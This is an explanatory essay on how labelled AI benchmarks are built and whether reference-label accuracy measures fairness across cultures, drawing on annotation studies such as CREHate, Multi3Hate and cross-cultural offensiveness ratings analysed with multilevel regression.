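# Cultural bias in labelled benchmarks, and whether accuracy against one labelling measures fairness

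## How a labelled benchmark scores a model, and what fairness between cultures could mean

A labelled benchmark is a fixed collection of material, such as questions, posts or images, together with the answers that its makers treat as correct. Researchers run an AI model on the collection and publish the percentage of its answers that match. It hardly matters who supplies the answers to arithmetic problems, but people in Lagos and Lyon may disagree about whether a joke is insulting, and the benchmark usually keeps only one answer. The question is whether high accuracy against one set of answers shows that a model is fair to all cultures when they judge the same material differently.

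### From a post to a score

Suppose a team building a benchmark for content moderation wants to label the post "My mother-in-law is staying for two weeks. Pray for me" as either "fine" or "offensive". The post is an *item*, one thing to judge or answer. The team shows it to five *annotators*, people who assign labels to items. Three live in country A and choose "fine". The other two live in country B, where jokes about a spouse's parents are bad manners, and they choose "offensive". The team needs an *aggregation* rule, a way of turning several labels into one. The most common rule is a majority vote, so the post enters the benchmark as "fine". The list of these final labels, one for each item, is the *reference labelling*, which engineers often call the ground truth or the gold labels.

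Some months later a company tests its model. The model reads the post, answers "fine" and earns a point. Had it answered "offensive", it would have earned nothing, although two of the five people who judged the post would have agreed with it. The final score is a simple share:

reference accuracy = (items on which the model gives the reference label) ÷ (all items)

*New Report*, a February 2026 notice from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), also describes accuracy as "the proportion of correct outputs across a benchmark's items". It separates accuracy on the items in the benchmark from accuracy on the wider universe of similar questions, which is often what a reader wants to know. That distinction clarifies which items the score covers but doesn't settle whose answers count as correct.

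The formula works with any labelling, not only the reference labels. The team could ask a larger number of people in country B about every post and use the majority answers as a *group labelling*. The model's *group accuracy* for country B is the share of posts on which it matches that labelling. Five invented posts show how the figures can differ.

| Post | Reference label | Majority in A | Majority in B | Model's answer |
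|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother-in-law joke | fine | fine | offensive | fine |
| Ethnic slur | offensive | offensive | offensive | offensive |
| Joke about a saint | fine | fine | offensive | fine |
| Boast about a football win | fine | fine | fine | fine |
| Swearing at a referee | fine | fine | offensive | offensive |

The model's reference accuracy is four out of five, or 80%. Its group accuracy is 80% for country A and 60% for country B. Its one error against the reference is on the swearing, where it gave the answer that most people in country B would have given.

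### Facts, conventions and judgements

How much that gap matters depends on what the labels record. Some record a fact. Pure water boils at 100 °C at normal sea-level pressure, so an annotator who writes 90 is wrong, even if most people in their country would write the same. But if the item doesn't state the pressure, someone high in the Andes has good grounds for a lower number. Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024), in *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift*, point out that annotators disagree even on tasks that look clear-cut, such as whether a picture of a bird counts as a "bird".

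Other labels record a local convention, such as which side of the road to drive on or how to open a letter politely. A question about a convention has a right answer once it names a place, but often not before. Oh, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *Culture is Everywhere*, give the example of Korean professional emails, which often greet a superior with a remark about the season or the weather. An annotator used to English business letters might mark this as padding. Someone can be plainly wrong about a convention, because it consists of what people in a place do and expect.

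Judgements differ from facts and conventions, because people who agree about all the facts and know all the conventions can still disagree about whether a joke is offensive or an act is wrong. Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea (2026), in *Whose Norms?*, built a set of such cases to test language models. In one, a guest feels uncomfortable about removing their shoes in a home where the host expects it. The convention is clear, but people can disagree about whether the guest should follow it. Borah and colleagues assume no single correct option for these cases, because either choice may be reasonable.

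A majority vote can still label a judgement, but the label then records which view was more common among the annotators. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) examines Arabic comments that three annotators had each labelled as sexist or not. Where they split, the majority label records, in the paper's words, "which side had two votes", and a model that agrees with the outvoted annotator counts as wrong. The models' errors were concentrated on these split comments. Disagreement does not excuse every error, though, because the models also flagged as sexist some comments that all three annotators had labelled not sexist, such as religious advice on modesty.

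The wording of a task can change the kind of label annotators give. Fleisig and colleagues describe an experiment in which annotators decided either whether an outfit matched a description or whether it broke a dress code containing the same description. They were less willing to say that an outfit broke the code than to say that it had the features the code prohibited. Answering the dress-code question meant judging a person, who might face consequences, as well as describing the clothes.

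### Culture and the traits that stand in for it

In the example, countries A and B stand in for cultures, as countries do in much of the research. *Towards Measuring and Modeling "Culture" in LLMs* (Adilazuarda, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 90 papers on culture in language models and found none that explicitly defined the word. Any descriptions they gave were broad, such as the way of life that sets a community apart from others. Researchers instead pick a *cultural proxy*, a recorded trait that stands in for a person's culture. *CultureMINE* (Chakraborty, Caplan and colleagues, 2026) found that, of 378 papers on culture in language technology, 72.8% used language as the main proxy, 22.2% used a country or region, and 5% used something else. *Culture is Not Trivia* (Zhou, Bamman and Bleaman, 2025) notes that religion and ethnicity are also used, and sees the variety of proxies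 as a sign that the field lacks a clear, unified conception of culture.

Researchers use proxies mostly for practical reasons. A recruitment form can easily record country of residence, but there is no standard way to record a way of life. Each person also belongs to several cultures at once, through religion, region, class and profession, and which one matters depends on the situation. Adilazuarda and colleagues accept proxies as a sensible strategy for that reason, provided that researchers say which aspect of culture they have measured.

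The obvious problem with treating a country as one culture is that it contains many. Madhusudan, More and colleagues (2026), in *Common to Whom?*, put everyday questions to people in five regions of India, and accepted an answer for a region when at least four of its five participants gave it. Every region had an accepted answer on 132 questions, but the answer was the same everywhere on only 52 of those (39.4%). The usual gift for new parents was jewellery in the north, bangles in the south and clothes in the east and west. The exact percentage deserves little weight, because five people are a small sample of a region with hundreds of millions of inhabitants and the rule for agreement was strict ("silk" and "silk and cotton" counted as different), but the variety is hard to dismiss. Borah and colleagues, who also put their dilemmas to people in five countries, found that participants agreed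 least when they judged situations set in their own country.

Language is no better as a boundary. Oh and colleagues cite work in which annotators from five English-speaking countries disagreed significantly about what counts as hate speech. *Hire Your Anthropologist! Rethinking Culture Benchmarks Through an Anthropological Lens* (2025) goes further, arguing that nation states are political constructions and that treating their borders as cultural ones hides ethnic, linguistic and religious differences. *Toward Culturally Grounded Natural Language Processing* (2026) takes a milder position, that proxies such as country and language are to some extent unavoidable and give a partial view of a culture. This position is more workable, because a study without proxies could not compare groups. But a group labelling for "India" or "Arabic speakers" is a majority opinion among people who share one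 trait. Minorities within the group can be outvoted, as country B's annotators were.

### Four senses of "fair"

Suppose that the company now announces that its moderation model is fair to both countries. It might mean *equal accuracy by one shared standard*. To check this, sort the posts by where their writers live, score all of them against the reference labelling, and compare the two percentages. With Y for the reference label, Ŷ for the model's answer and G for the writer's group, the condition is:

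P(Ŷ = Y | G = a) = P(Ŷ = Y | G = b)

Equal accuracy means that the model's output is equally likely to match the label in both groups. Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment*, show that a model can meet this condition and still treat the groups unequally. In their example, two men and two women apply for loans, and one man and one woman can repay. A model approves both men and refuses both women. It is right about one man and one woman, so its accuracy is 50% for each sex, but the woman who could have repaid gets no loan.

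The company might instead mean *equal errors*, which the loan model fails. Here the model must make each kind of mistake at the same rate for every group. Harmless posts from country B must run the same risk of removal as harmless posts from country A, and offensive posts must have the same chance of slipping through. Researchers call this equalized odds, and for every pair of labels j and k it requires:

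P(Ŷ = k | G = a, Y = j) = P(Ŷ = k | G = b, Y = j)

Equal errors is a stricter test than equal accuracy of how a model applies a standard, but both take the standard as given. A model that reproduces every reference label passes both tests, and Grazioso and colleagues warn that enforcing equal errors may then perpetuate any prejudice in the labels. In the table of five posts, if the company changed the model's answer on the swearing to match the reference label, reference accuracy would rise from 80% to 100%, but group accuracy for country B would fall from 60% to 40%.

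Someone in country B might therefore ask for *equal accuracy by each group's own standard*, which compares how often the model matches A's labels with how often it matches B's. The groups here are the readers who judge the posts, whereas equal accuracy by a shared standard and equal errors grouped posts by their writers. One model can't fully match both groups when they disagree, because a single answer to a post that A calls fine and B calls offensive can agree with only one of them. *Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (2026) reports a related limit for ratings of how severe cyberbullying is. A model that learned to predict how annotators' judgements divide matched each demographic group better than a model that learned only the majority label, but the gap between the groups stayed, because one shared model "cannot encode which group is right on a given comment". Equal accuracy can also be low, since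 a model that matched each country's own labels only 55% of the time would pass.

Finally, the company might mean that *each group had a say in the standard*, which concerns how the labels were made rather than how the model behaves. Fleisig and colleagues describe a range of practices from "democratic" labelling, in which every annotator's vote weighs the same, to "expert-driven" labelling, which asks only the better informed. They would not let people without medical training label a medical task, but they want all of a community's members to give their views on its norms. They also count lived experience as expertise, which gives the people most affected by a decision a claim to more than an equal vote. A group can have a say and still not get the label it votes for. Country B's two annotators were outvoted on the mother-in-law joke, and they would lose every similar vote in a pool with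 the same make-up.

These senses of fairness differ mainly over judgements. For a fact such as the boiling point of water, every culture should be held to the same standard, and equal accuracy and equal errors are most of what a user could ask of the scoring. For a convention, the makers of a benchmark can name the place in the question and use the answer that people there give, although Madhusudan and colleagues' results suggest that "in India" will often be too broad. Oh and colleagues object that accuracy assumes a single correct answer and so penalises answers that are valid in another culture. Their objection is strongest where people in the same place disagree, because naming the place does not then settle the answer.

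## How reference labels are made and where culture enters

In the mother-in-law example, country B's annotators lost a vote after the team had already chosen the labels "fine" and "offensive", picked the post, hired five people and told them what to look for. Each of these earlier decisions can also favour one culture's reading.

### Categories and items

Labelling starts with a list of permitted answers. Cui, Huang and Adel (2025), in *Bias in, Bias out*, point out that labels such as "polite" and "offensive" often don't carry over cleanly into other languages or communities. They also argue that the usual choice between "positive", "negative" and "neutral" tends to reflect Western emotional norms and overlooks irony and ambivalence. Fleisig and colleagues cite research on image labellers in Venezuela whose apparent errors arose because English words and their Spanish translations covered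 slightly different sets of objects, so the labellers may have been using the Spanish words correctly.

Categories differ within English too. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) examined three collections of tweets then in wide use. The first used the labels racism, sexism and neither. The second used hate speech, offensive language and neither, and the third used hateful, abusive, spam and none of these. A tweet swearing at a referee would probably be labelled "neither" in the first collection, offensive in the second and abusive in the third.

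The list of categories also affects the score. *Position: Every Ground Truth is a Human Construction, not an Objective Truth* (Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff, 2026) describes a model that sorted the surface of Mars into 14 types of terrain with 74% accuracy. When its makers merged the types into five and trained a new model, accuracy rose to 92%.

The team then gathers items. In *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations*, Lee, Jung and colleagues (2023) compared seven earlier hate-speech datasets with CREHate, their own collection of 1,580 English posts labelled in five countries. All seven earlier datasets contain Twitter posts. Lee and colleagues list the United States as the source country of each dataset, but for six they infer this from the large American share of the platforms' users.

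To find what such collections miss, Lee and colleagues asked people in Australia, Britain, Singapore and South Africa which groups were common targets of hatred and what words people used for them. They then searched Reddit and the comments on YouTube news channels. One South African post calls a political party, the EFF, a terrorist organisation. An annotator who has never heard of the EFF can't easily tell whether that is hatred of a group or ordinary political abuse.

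The texts in a collection can come from a much narrower group than a country's population. Sap and colleagues note that in one of their three tweet collections, a single user wrote 99% of the racist tweets and two users wrote 70% of the sexist ones.

### Recruiting annotators

Lee and colleagues' comparison of seven datasets lists the annotators' countries for only one, the United States and Canada. Without that record for the other six, nobody can work out how each group labelled the data or check whether one country supplied most of the votes.

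The gap extends beyond hate speech. In *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) audited 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 language technology papers published between 2018 and 2025. They used a language model to extract the details, after checking that it agreed with their final human labels about as well as two human readers agreed with each other. The papers frequently reported how annotators were recruited and how much they labelled, but often left out their social background, training and command of the language. Reporting has improved, but unevenly.

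Researchers often recruit annotators through websites that offer small paid tasks. These websites reach some populations much better than others. Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026), in *The Consensus Trap*, reviewed 346 papers on annotation and report that about 60% of potential contributors in emerging economies have only a smartphone, on which most annotation tasks are unusable. *SemEval-2026 Task 7* (2026), a competition on everyday knowledge in different cultures, recruited annotators for Japanese, French and Australian English through one such website, Prolific. For languages with few speakers on Prolific, a "language lead" recruited people directly. This brings in languages the website would miss, but the result may depend on whom the lead knows.

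Even recruiting labellers from many countries doesn't guarantee that the labels will preserve their differences. ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, drew on about 49,000 workers from 167 countries. According to Högberg and colleagues, its makers assumed that the workers' answers would reflect a universal understanding of the images, and kept an image only when enough workers agreed about it.

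Annotators grouped by country can still differ in other ways, such as age. For each country, Lee and colleagues recruited nationals who lived there and had spent most of their lives there. But 73% of the South African annotators were in their twenties, compared with 3% of the Americans, so the South African labels also largely reflect the views of young people.

### What the instructions ask for

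Small additions to annotators' instructions can change their answers. Sap and colleagues tested this in 2019 on tweets in African American English (AAE), a dialect used by many Black Americans and some other people. Some expressions that sound rude in general American English are harmless in AAE. For example, "I saw his ass yesterday" means "I saw him yesterday". An annotator who doesn't know this may mark a harmless tweet as offensive.

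The experiment used 1,351 tweets that varied in dialect and degree of abuse. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, another website for small paid tasks, judged whether each tweet was offensive to them and whether it could be offensive to anyone. They could answer "yes", "maybe" or "no". One group of 110 workers saw only the tweet. Another 143 also saw the dialect that a program had guessed from the tweet's words, and another 81 saw the tweet with the writer's likely race, which Sap and colleagues inferred from the dialect. Five people from each group judged each tweet. The table gives the share of "yes" answers for the tweets in AAE.

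| What the workers saw | Could offend anyone | Offensive to the worker |
|---|---|---|
| Tweet only | 42.5% | 26.9% |
| Tweet and likely dialect | 33.1% | 23.2% |
| Tweet and writer's likely race | 30.1% | 18.0% |

Both kinds of information lowered the ratings on the question about anyone by more than chance would explain, but only the information about race did so on the question about the workers' own offence.

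Workers in the two informed groups also read that certain words are usually less toxic when members of a minority use them, so the experiment can't separate the effect of knowing the dialect from that of the advice. Sap and colleagues add that people who don't want to seem prejudiced may have adjusted their answers. About three quarters of the workers were white, so although the results show that instructions can change labels a good deal, they don't show which labels AAE speakers would have given.

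Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) argue in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* that whether instructions should steer annotators depends on what the labels are for. In *descriptive* annotation, annotators say what they think, and the dataset works like a detailed opinion survey. In *prescriptive* annotation, they apply a written rule whether or not they agree with it, as a moderator at a social media company applies its content policy.

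Röttger and colleagues tried both on 60 annotators in the United Kingdom, who labelled the same 200 tweets as hateful or not. They chose tweets that had split earlier annotators two to one, so disagreement was likely. Twenty people gave their personal view, and pairs of them agreed on average 73.9% of the time. Twenty others applied detailed guidelines and agreed 93.7% of the time. The remaining twenty had only a short definition of hate speech and agreed 72.5% of the time. Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.20, 0.78 and 0.15 respectively. The short definition did not increase agreement, and Röttger and colleagues take this to mean that annotators with little guidance fall back on their own views.

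A single label is easier to defend when annotators apply a written rule, such as a content policy. If two annotators disagree about whether a post breaks the policy, either one of them has misapplied it and the team can correct them, or the policy is unclear and the team can rewrite it. Outsiders can also read the rule and object to it. Descriptive labels, which record annotators' own views, have no such rule. All five annotators of the mother-in-law joke may have reported their views accurately, so keeping only "fine" discards some of the information a survey is meant to collect.

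But culture still enters the labels when there is a written rule, because whoever writes it makes the choice that annotators would otherwise have made. Röttger and colleagues warn that this risks ignoring minority beliefs if marginalised people have no part in writing the rule. No rule covers every case, so annotators still use their own judgement in some. And since all 60 participants lived in one country, the experiment doesn't show whether annotators in Singapore and South Africa would apply the same guidelines in the same way.

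Teams can also mix the two approaches. Lee and colleagues gave annotators in all five countries one definition of hate speech, then asked them to label each post from their own cultural perspective and to consider how people of their nationality would see it. A "hate" label from such a task might reflect the annotator's reading of the definition, their personal opinion, or their guess about how others of their nationality would see the post.

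### Screening by test questions

Some annotators rush through a task to earn more money, and a benchmark's makers have to catch them. *A General Model for Aggregating Annotations* (2023) describes two common tools. An *attention check* is a question unrelated to the task, such as "What is the third word on this page?". A *gold question* looks like an ordinary item, but the makers have fixed its answer in advance and use it to grade the annotator.

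Attention checks also have drawbacks. *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks* (2024) left them out of its human survey, partly because earlier research had found that they lead to too few young and less educated participants. But annotators can't fail an attention check because of their opinions about jokes. Gold questions are riskier when the task is a judgement, because they can exclude people for disagreeing about what the benchmark is supposed to record.

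Fifteen candidates to annotate *MultiProSE* (2025), a dataset of Arabic texts labelled for propaganda, sentiment and emotion, took an exam on 100 texts with fixed answers, which language experts had reviewed. They had to score above 70% on both sentiment and emotion, and the three with the highest scores became the annotators. This is a sensible way to find people who read Arabic carefully, but it also selects those whose sense of emotion is closest to the answer key.

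*Towards Cross-lingual Values Judgment* (2026) tests how models judge content against values in several languages. Each batch of 50 texts included ten that the researchers had already judged very likely to be inappropriate. They considered the annotation for a language satisfactory if native speakers called more than 95% of these texts inappropriate. Careless annotators would fall short of 95%, but so would careful annotators from a culture that found the texts acceptable, and the percentage alone doesn't show which was the case.

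Lee and colleagues took more care over this, drawing their hidden test questions from posts on which every annotator in every country had already agreed, so that no one could be disqualified for giving their country's usual answer. An individual with an unusual view could still fail, and anyone who failed a single check was excluded from the dataset. The instructions also warned that wrong answers on the quality control task might lead to rejection of the work. Munir and colleagues describe how such warnings can lead workers who fear losing their pay to suppress their own view and guess what the client wants.

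Teams can also compare annotators with one another and remove those who stand out. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025) tested three such methods on two datasets in which the spammers were already known. One contained ratings of harmful language from 123 people, 19 of them spammers, and the other was a survey of 207 crowdworkers, 40 of them spammers. The methods often removed honest people who disagreed with the others. Most spammers could not be told apart from honest annotators, and the rest tended to repeat one answer rather than choose at random. A method that rewards agreement can rate someone who always clicks the most popular answer as very reliable. The researchers advise removing fewer than 5% of annotators in this way.

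Researchers can also ask annotators to explain their choices. For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), researchers collected people's preferences between AI answers in several countries. They removed more than 350 annotators who had repeatedly failed quality checks, but they also had annotators explain 28% of their choices in writing. A written reason takes longer to read than a test score, but it can show that an annotator thought carefully before giving an unexpected answer.

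### Combining votes and reusing the result

Most teams then take the majority answer and drop the rest. When there is no majority, someone has to decide. In *CEI* (2026), a benchmark of how well language models grasp implied meaning, three annotators chose the emotion that fitted each scenario. In 31.3% of scenarios, all three chose different emotions, and a "meta-annotator" decided the label. This person considered whether the three agreed that the emotion was pleasant or unpleasant, and whether one of them seemed to have misread the scenario. Judging that someone has misread a scenario depends on how one expects people to feel in it, so a meta-annotator from another culture might have overruled a different annotator.

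The choice of voters matters even when there is a clear majority. Munir and colleagues cite work on "juries", in which a model predicts how a panel with a chosen social make-up would label a comment. Changing the panel's make-up changed 14% of the decisions about whether comments were toxic.

Once a dataset is public, other researchers use it as ground truth and inherit its makers' choices. SBIC, a 2020 collection of offensive posts, took tweets from all three of the collections that Sap and colleagues examined. Lee and colleagues then took 980 of CREHate's posts from SBIC. They had these posts labelled again in every country in their study, which replaced SBIC's labels but kept its selection of posts. To compensate, they added 600 posts from outside the United States.

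Researchers who keep the old labels take a bigger risk. Cui and colleagues describe a 2023 test of hate-speech classifiers trained on American data in English. On translated posts from other languages, including Korean and Arabic, the classifiers missed four times as many hateful posts, and their F1 score, which reflects both missed cases and false alarms, fell by up to 42%. Cui and colleagues attribute the drop to the annotation of the American data, but some of it may come from the translation, or from targets of hatred that American posts rarely mention.

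Later users of a dataset may not be able to see what its makers decided. Högberg and colleagues describe a widely used dataset that divides mushrooms into edible and poisonous. Its source also included mushrooms of unknown edibility, which the makers counted as poisonous, and the dataset no longer shows which ones these were. Högberg and colleagues find the documentation of ImageNet's most popular version too thin for others to judge whether it suits their purpose. Labels can also reflect when they were made. Munir and colleagues report that people tagging images mentioned race and weight more often during periods of social unrest, and those tags stay in the dataset after the unrest has passed.

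### Whether construction is a fault

In a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), Högberg and colleagues argue from choices like these that every ground truth is a human construction. Someone has to decide where and when to observe, which features to record, which labels to allow and who will assign them. Other decisions would have produced a different ground truth for the same task. They therefore hold that a model's accuracy against a ground truth is reliable only in a particular context, and call this "situated reliability".

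Högberg and colleagues apply this to physical measurement as well as to opinions. One catalogue of craters on Mars counted a crater as "fresh" only if there was a picture of the same spot from before the impact, so a recent crater without an earlier picture would not count, however new it looked. They reject the objection that experts can simply report what is there, because medical experts disagree with each other and sometimes with their own earlier readings. They also don't think more data would solve the problem, since people have to choose that data too.

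Other choices would have given other labels, but that doesn't make all the possible labellings equally good. People invented the Celsius scale, and a thermometer can still give a wrong reading on it. Counting doubtful mushrooms as poisonous was a good choice for anybody who plans to eat them, but a poor one for a botanist who wants to know what has been established about them. People also make content policies, and these can be clear, public and consistently applied.

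Högberg and colleagues would accept most of this. They say that a ground truth becomes "better, sharper, more useful" when its makers admit what it is for, though it then fits fewer situations. They also want researchers to build several ground truths for the same problem and compare a model's results on each. They object to treating one labelling as neutral, but a labelling can be useful without being neutral.

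The comparison with thermometers is limited, though. The choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit matters little because anyone can convert one into the other, but no formula converts country A's verdict on the mother-in-law joke into country B's. The makers of a moderation benchmark therefore owe people in country B a reason for using A's standard. Giving one is much easier if they applied a published policy, which they can at least defend, than if they counted the votes of whoever was available.

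## How much labels differ between cultures

It would matter little whose standard a benchmark used if people in country B would have given nearly every post the same label as people in country A. Researchers test this by asking people in several countries to label the same items and comparing the answers. Any two groups will disagree about some posts, even if both come from the same town, so a comparison between countries means little without an estimate of how much disagreement to expect by chance.

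### Five countries and one set of posts

For CREHate, Lee and colleagues had five annotators in each of five countries (Australia, Britain, Singapore, South Africa and the United States) judge every post, and used each country's majority answer as its label. All five countries gave the same label to 56.2% of the 1,580 posts. Four of the five agreed on another 25.5%, and the countries split three to two on the rest.

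On average, two of these countries gave the same label to 78.8% of the posts. Australia and Britain agreed most often (83.7%), and Singapore and South Africa least often (74.0%). Agreement was higher on the posts from SBIC, the older and largely American collection (80.5%), than on those that Lee and colleagues gathered with local search words (76.2%). A dataset of American posts may therefore make countries look more alike than they are.

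Two of the researchers read 400 of the 692 disputed posts and recorded a likely reason for each split. They attributed 44.3% of the disagreement to ambiguity, most often sarcasm, and 37.5% to subjectivity, such as strong opinions on a divisive topic. Neither reason is specific to nationality, since two Australians can also disagree about whether a remark is sarcastic.

### How much disagreement chance produces

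Each country's label rests on only five votes, so two countries with the same views can get different labels, especially when opinion is closely divided. Suppose that 60% of people in each country consider a post hateful. A panel of five will then have a majority for "hate" about 68% of the time, and panels from the two countries will give the same label only 57% of the time. If 90% of people consider it hateful, the panels will agree 98% of the time.

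To measure this effect, Lee and colleagues ignored nationality and drew two groups of five at random from each post's 25 annotations. They took the majority label in each group and counted how often the two majorities matched across the dataset, repeating the draw 100,000 times. The mixed groups agreed on 81% of posts on average, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points between draws. Agreement between Singapore and South Africa was 8.4 standard deviations below that average, between Britain and Singapore 5.0 below, and between Australia and Britain 3.2 above. Random grouping would almost never produce gaps that large.

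Much of the raw disagreement in this comparison has little to do with nationality. Mixed groups disagreed with each other on about 19% of posts and pairs of countries on 21.2%, so sorting annotators by country added only about two percentage points on average, and seven for Singapore and South Africa. These figures probably understate the effect of nationality, because differences between the countries within a mixed group make its majority label less stable. Comparing two panels from the same country would be a cleaner test, but it would need ten annotators per country for each post.

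Lee and colleagues also checked whether some countries were stricter than others. McNemar's test uses only the posts that two countries labelled differently, and counts how often each country's label was "hate". If neither country is stricter, the two counts should be about equal. They were clearly unequal for eight of the ten pairs of countries.

Showing that culture caused these differences is harder. All the Singaporean annotators were recruited through the website Tictag and all the Americans through Mechanical Turk, while Prolific supplied the other three countries. Singapore's labels differed most from everyone else's, and part of that may reflect who works on Tictag. Countries did agree less when they were further apart on an index of cultural distance (a correlation of −0.66), which suggests that culture played a part. But that correlation is based on ten pairs of countries drawn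 from only five, so one unusual country affects four of the pairs.

### The same memes in five languages

CREHate covers only English, so it leaves out most of the world's cultures. In *Multi3Hate*, Bui, von der Wense and Lauscher (2025) used memes to compare countries that speak different languages. They used software to translate 450 English captions into German, Spanish, Hindi and Mandarin. Native speakers corrected the translations in two rounds, and the researchers then put each caption on the original picture. After a trial round of labelling, they kept 300 memes, balanced between hateful and harmless. At least five native speakers in each of five countries then judged the version in their own language. The researchers recruited all of them through Prolific, so a difference between recruitment websites can't explain the results.

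| | CREHate | Multi3Hate |
|---|---|---|
| Items | 1,580 posts | 300 memes |
| All five countries agree | 56.2% | 44% |
| Average agreement between two countries | 78.8% | 74% |
| Highest agreement | 83.7% (Australia and Britain) | 78% (Germany and United States) |
| Lowest agreement | 74.0% (Singapore and South Africa) | 67% (India and United States) |
| Average agreement between mixed groups | 81% | 79% |

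Pairs of countries agreed less often than mixed groups did, by about five percentage points on average and twelve for India and the United States. This gap was wider than in CREHate, and it was significant for seven of the ten pairs. American annotators labelled the fewest memes as hate speech (51%) and Chinese annotators the most (63%).

Some memes can only be understood by people who know about particular local events. One caption reads "just in time for new year in cologne", and only the German annotators considered it hateful. People filed about 1,200 criminal complaints over events in Cologne on New Year's Eve 2015, nearly half of them for sexual offences, and a bitter national argument about refugees followed.

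Agreement also depended on the topic. On average, two countries agreed on 78% of the memes about religion but only 61% of those about transgender people. China and the United States agreed on just 42% of the memes about transgender people, which is below the 50% expected from coin tosses. The memes on this topic used only three pictures with various captions, so the exact figure is uncertain.

Bui and colleagues asked seven people with ties to both India and the United States why annotators from the two countries had labelled the disputed memes differently. About 85% of the explanations concerned matters such as social norms, sensitivity about minorities, political history, or stereotypes that exist in only one of the countries. Translation errors accounted for 5.2% and ambiguity for 10.3%. The seven knew they were explaining a difference between countries, which would incline them towards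 cultural explanations even where a label rested on a three-to-two vote that might have gone the other way with different annotators.

Neither dataset measures how often people from different countries would disagree about ordinary posts. Bui and colleagues chose sensitive political and social topics so that culture would matter, and Lee and colleagues searched for posts containing words used to insult particular groups. Most online posts are less contentious, so people from different countries would presumably agree about more of them.

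### Offensiveness in 21 countries

In a study of only five countries, one unusual group of annotators can change the overall result. *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2024) recruited 4,309 people from 21 countries, grouped into eight regions. Each person rated 40 English comments on a scale from 0 ("not offensive at all") to 4 ("extremely offensive"). At least three people from every region rated each of the 4,554 comments, half of which the researchers had chosen because they were likely to divide opinion.

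Average ratings were highest in the study's Arab Culture region (1.19) and lowest in Oceania and in the group of China, Japan, South Korea and Vietnam (0.80 each). Of the 28 pairs of regions, 25 differed by more than chance would explain. The differences remained when the researchers controlled separately for age, gender and socio-economic status. They were somewhat smaller, but still present, among the half of participants who had received a definition of extremely offensive language.

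The largest gap between regions, 0.39 of a point, was small compared with the standard deviation within each region, which was between 1.2 and 1.5. Davani and colleagues attributed 39.5% of the variation in ratings to differences between individuals, 2.9% to differences between countries, and 0.7% to differences between regions. The rest came from the comments themselves and from variation that the analysis couldn't explain.

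To understand the individual differences, the researchers gave participants a questionnaire about six moral values. Two of these helped explain why regions differed. One was care, a concern to protect others from physical and emotional harm, and the other was purity, a concern to avoid bodily and spiritual contamination. The researchers then split each person's score into a national and a personal part:

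person's care score = average score in their country + person's difference from that average

People who scored one point above their country's average for care rated comments 0.14 points more offensive, a result very unlikely to be chance. A one-point difference between countries' averages was associated with a larger increase of 0.27 points, but that estimate was too uncertain to rule out chance (p = 0.087). The study had thousands of individuals but only 21 national averages, so it could measure the personal effect precisely and the national one only roughly. It therefore doesn't show that the national effect is smaller, although Davani and colleagues conclude that people's own values matter more than their country's norms.

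### Multilevel regression, step by step

Davani and colleagues used a form of multilevel regression, which estimates several sources of variation at once. Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, applied it to every suitable dataset they could find. They started from 1,062 records of research on harmful content and AI safety and found only eight datasets that recorded both where annotators came from and traits such as age and gender.

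Saakyan and colleagues sorted annotators into *cultural zones*, groups of countries with similar answers to the World Values Survey and some shared history. The zones don't always follow geography. The Philippines, for instance, is in the Latin American zone.

They began with a regression that leaves culture out. It describes the rating H that annotator i gives to item j as a sum:

Hᵢⱼ = β₀ + uᵢ + vⱼ + εᵢⱼ

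Here β₀ is the average rating, uᵢ is how much stricter or more lenient annotator i is than average, vⱼ is how much worse item j is than average, and εᵢⱼ is the remainder. Suppose the average rating is 1.0 and a strict annotator (+0.5) rates a rude post (+1.2). These add up to 2.7, so if she gives the post a 3, the remainder is +0.3.

The annotator term prevents the common mistake of treating one person's labels as independent evidence about their country. If one strict person labels 40 posts, counting the 40 harsh labels as separate pieces of evidence makes the estimate for that country seem far more precise than it is.

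Next, Saakyan and colleagues added the annotator's cultural zone:

Hᵢⱼ = β₀ + β_C·Cᵢ + uᵢ + vⱼ + εᵢⱼ

Cᵢ is the zone, and β_C contains one number for each zone, which is how much higher or lower people there rate than people in a reference zone. The strict annotator's +0.5 might now split into +0.1 that she shares with others in her zone and +0.4 that is specific to her.

Adding a term to a model always improves its fit at least slightly, even if the term is irrelevant, so a likelihood-ratio test checks whether the improvement is larger than an irrelevant term would usually produce. The researchers also compared how much annotators varied before and after they added the zones. The variation between annotators would drop to zero if everyone in the same zone were equally strict. They then repeated the test in a regression that already included age, gender and, where available, ethnicity, to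 see whether adding zones still improved the fit.

| Dataset | What annotators judged | Drop in variance between annotators from zone alone | Zone alone improves fit | Zone improves fit beyond demographic traits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIVE | Safety of AI images | 2.6% | Yes | No |
| CulturalFrames | Stereotypes in AI images | 18.4% | Yes | Yes |
| PRISM | Safety of AI conversations | 1.4% | Yes | Yes |
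| DICES-990 | Safety of AI conversations | 7.6% | Yes | Yes |
| NLPositionality | Hate speech | 1.7% | No | No |
| D3CODE (Davani and colleagues) | Offensive comments | 5.2% | Yes | Yes |
| CREHate | Hate speech | 0.4% | No | Yes |
| Severity | Kinds of harmful content | 3.3% | Yes | Yes |

Cultural zone alone improved the fit in six of the eight datasets and reduced the variance between annotators by 5.1% on average, about as much as demographic traits alone (5.2%). CulturalFrames raises the average for zones considerably, and the median for zones across the eight datasets is about 2.9%. In CulturalFrames, annotators from each culture judged their own set of images, so some of the difference may come from the images.

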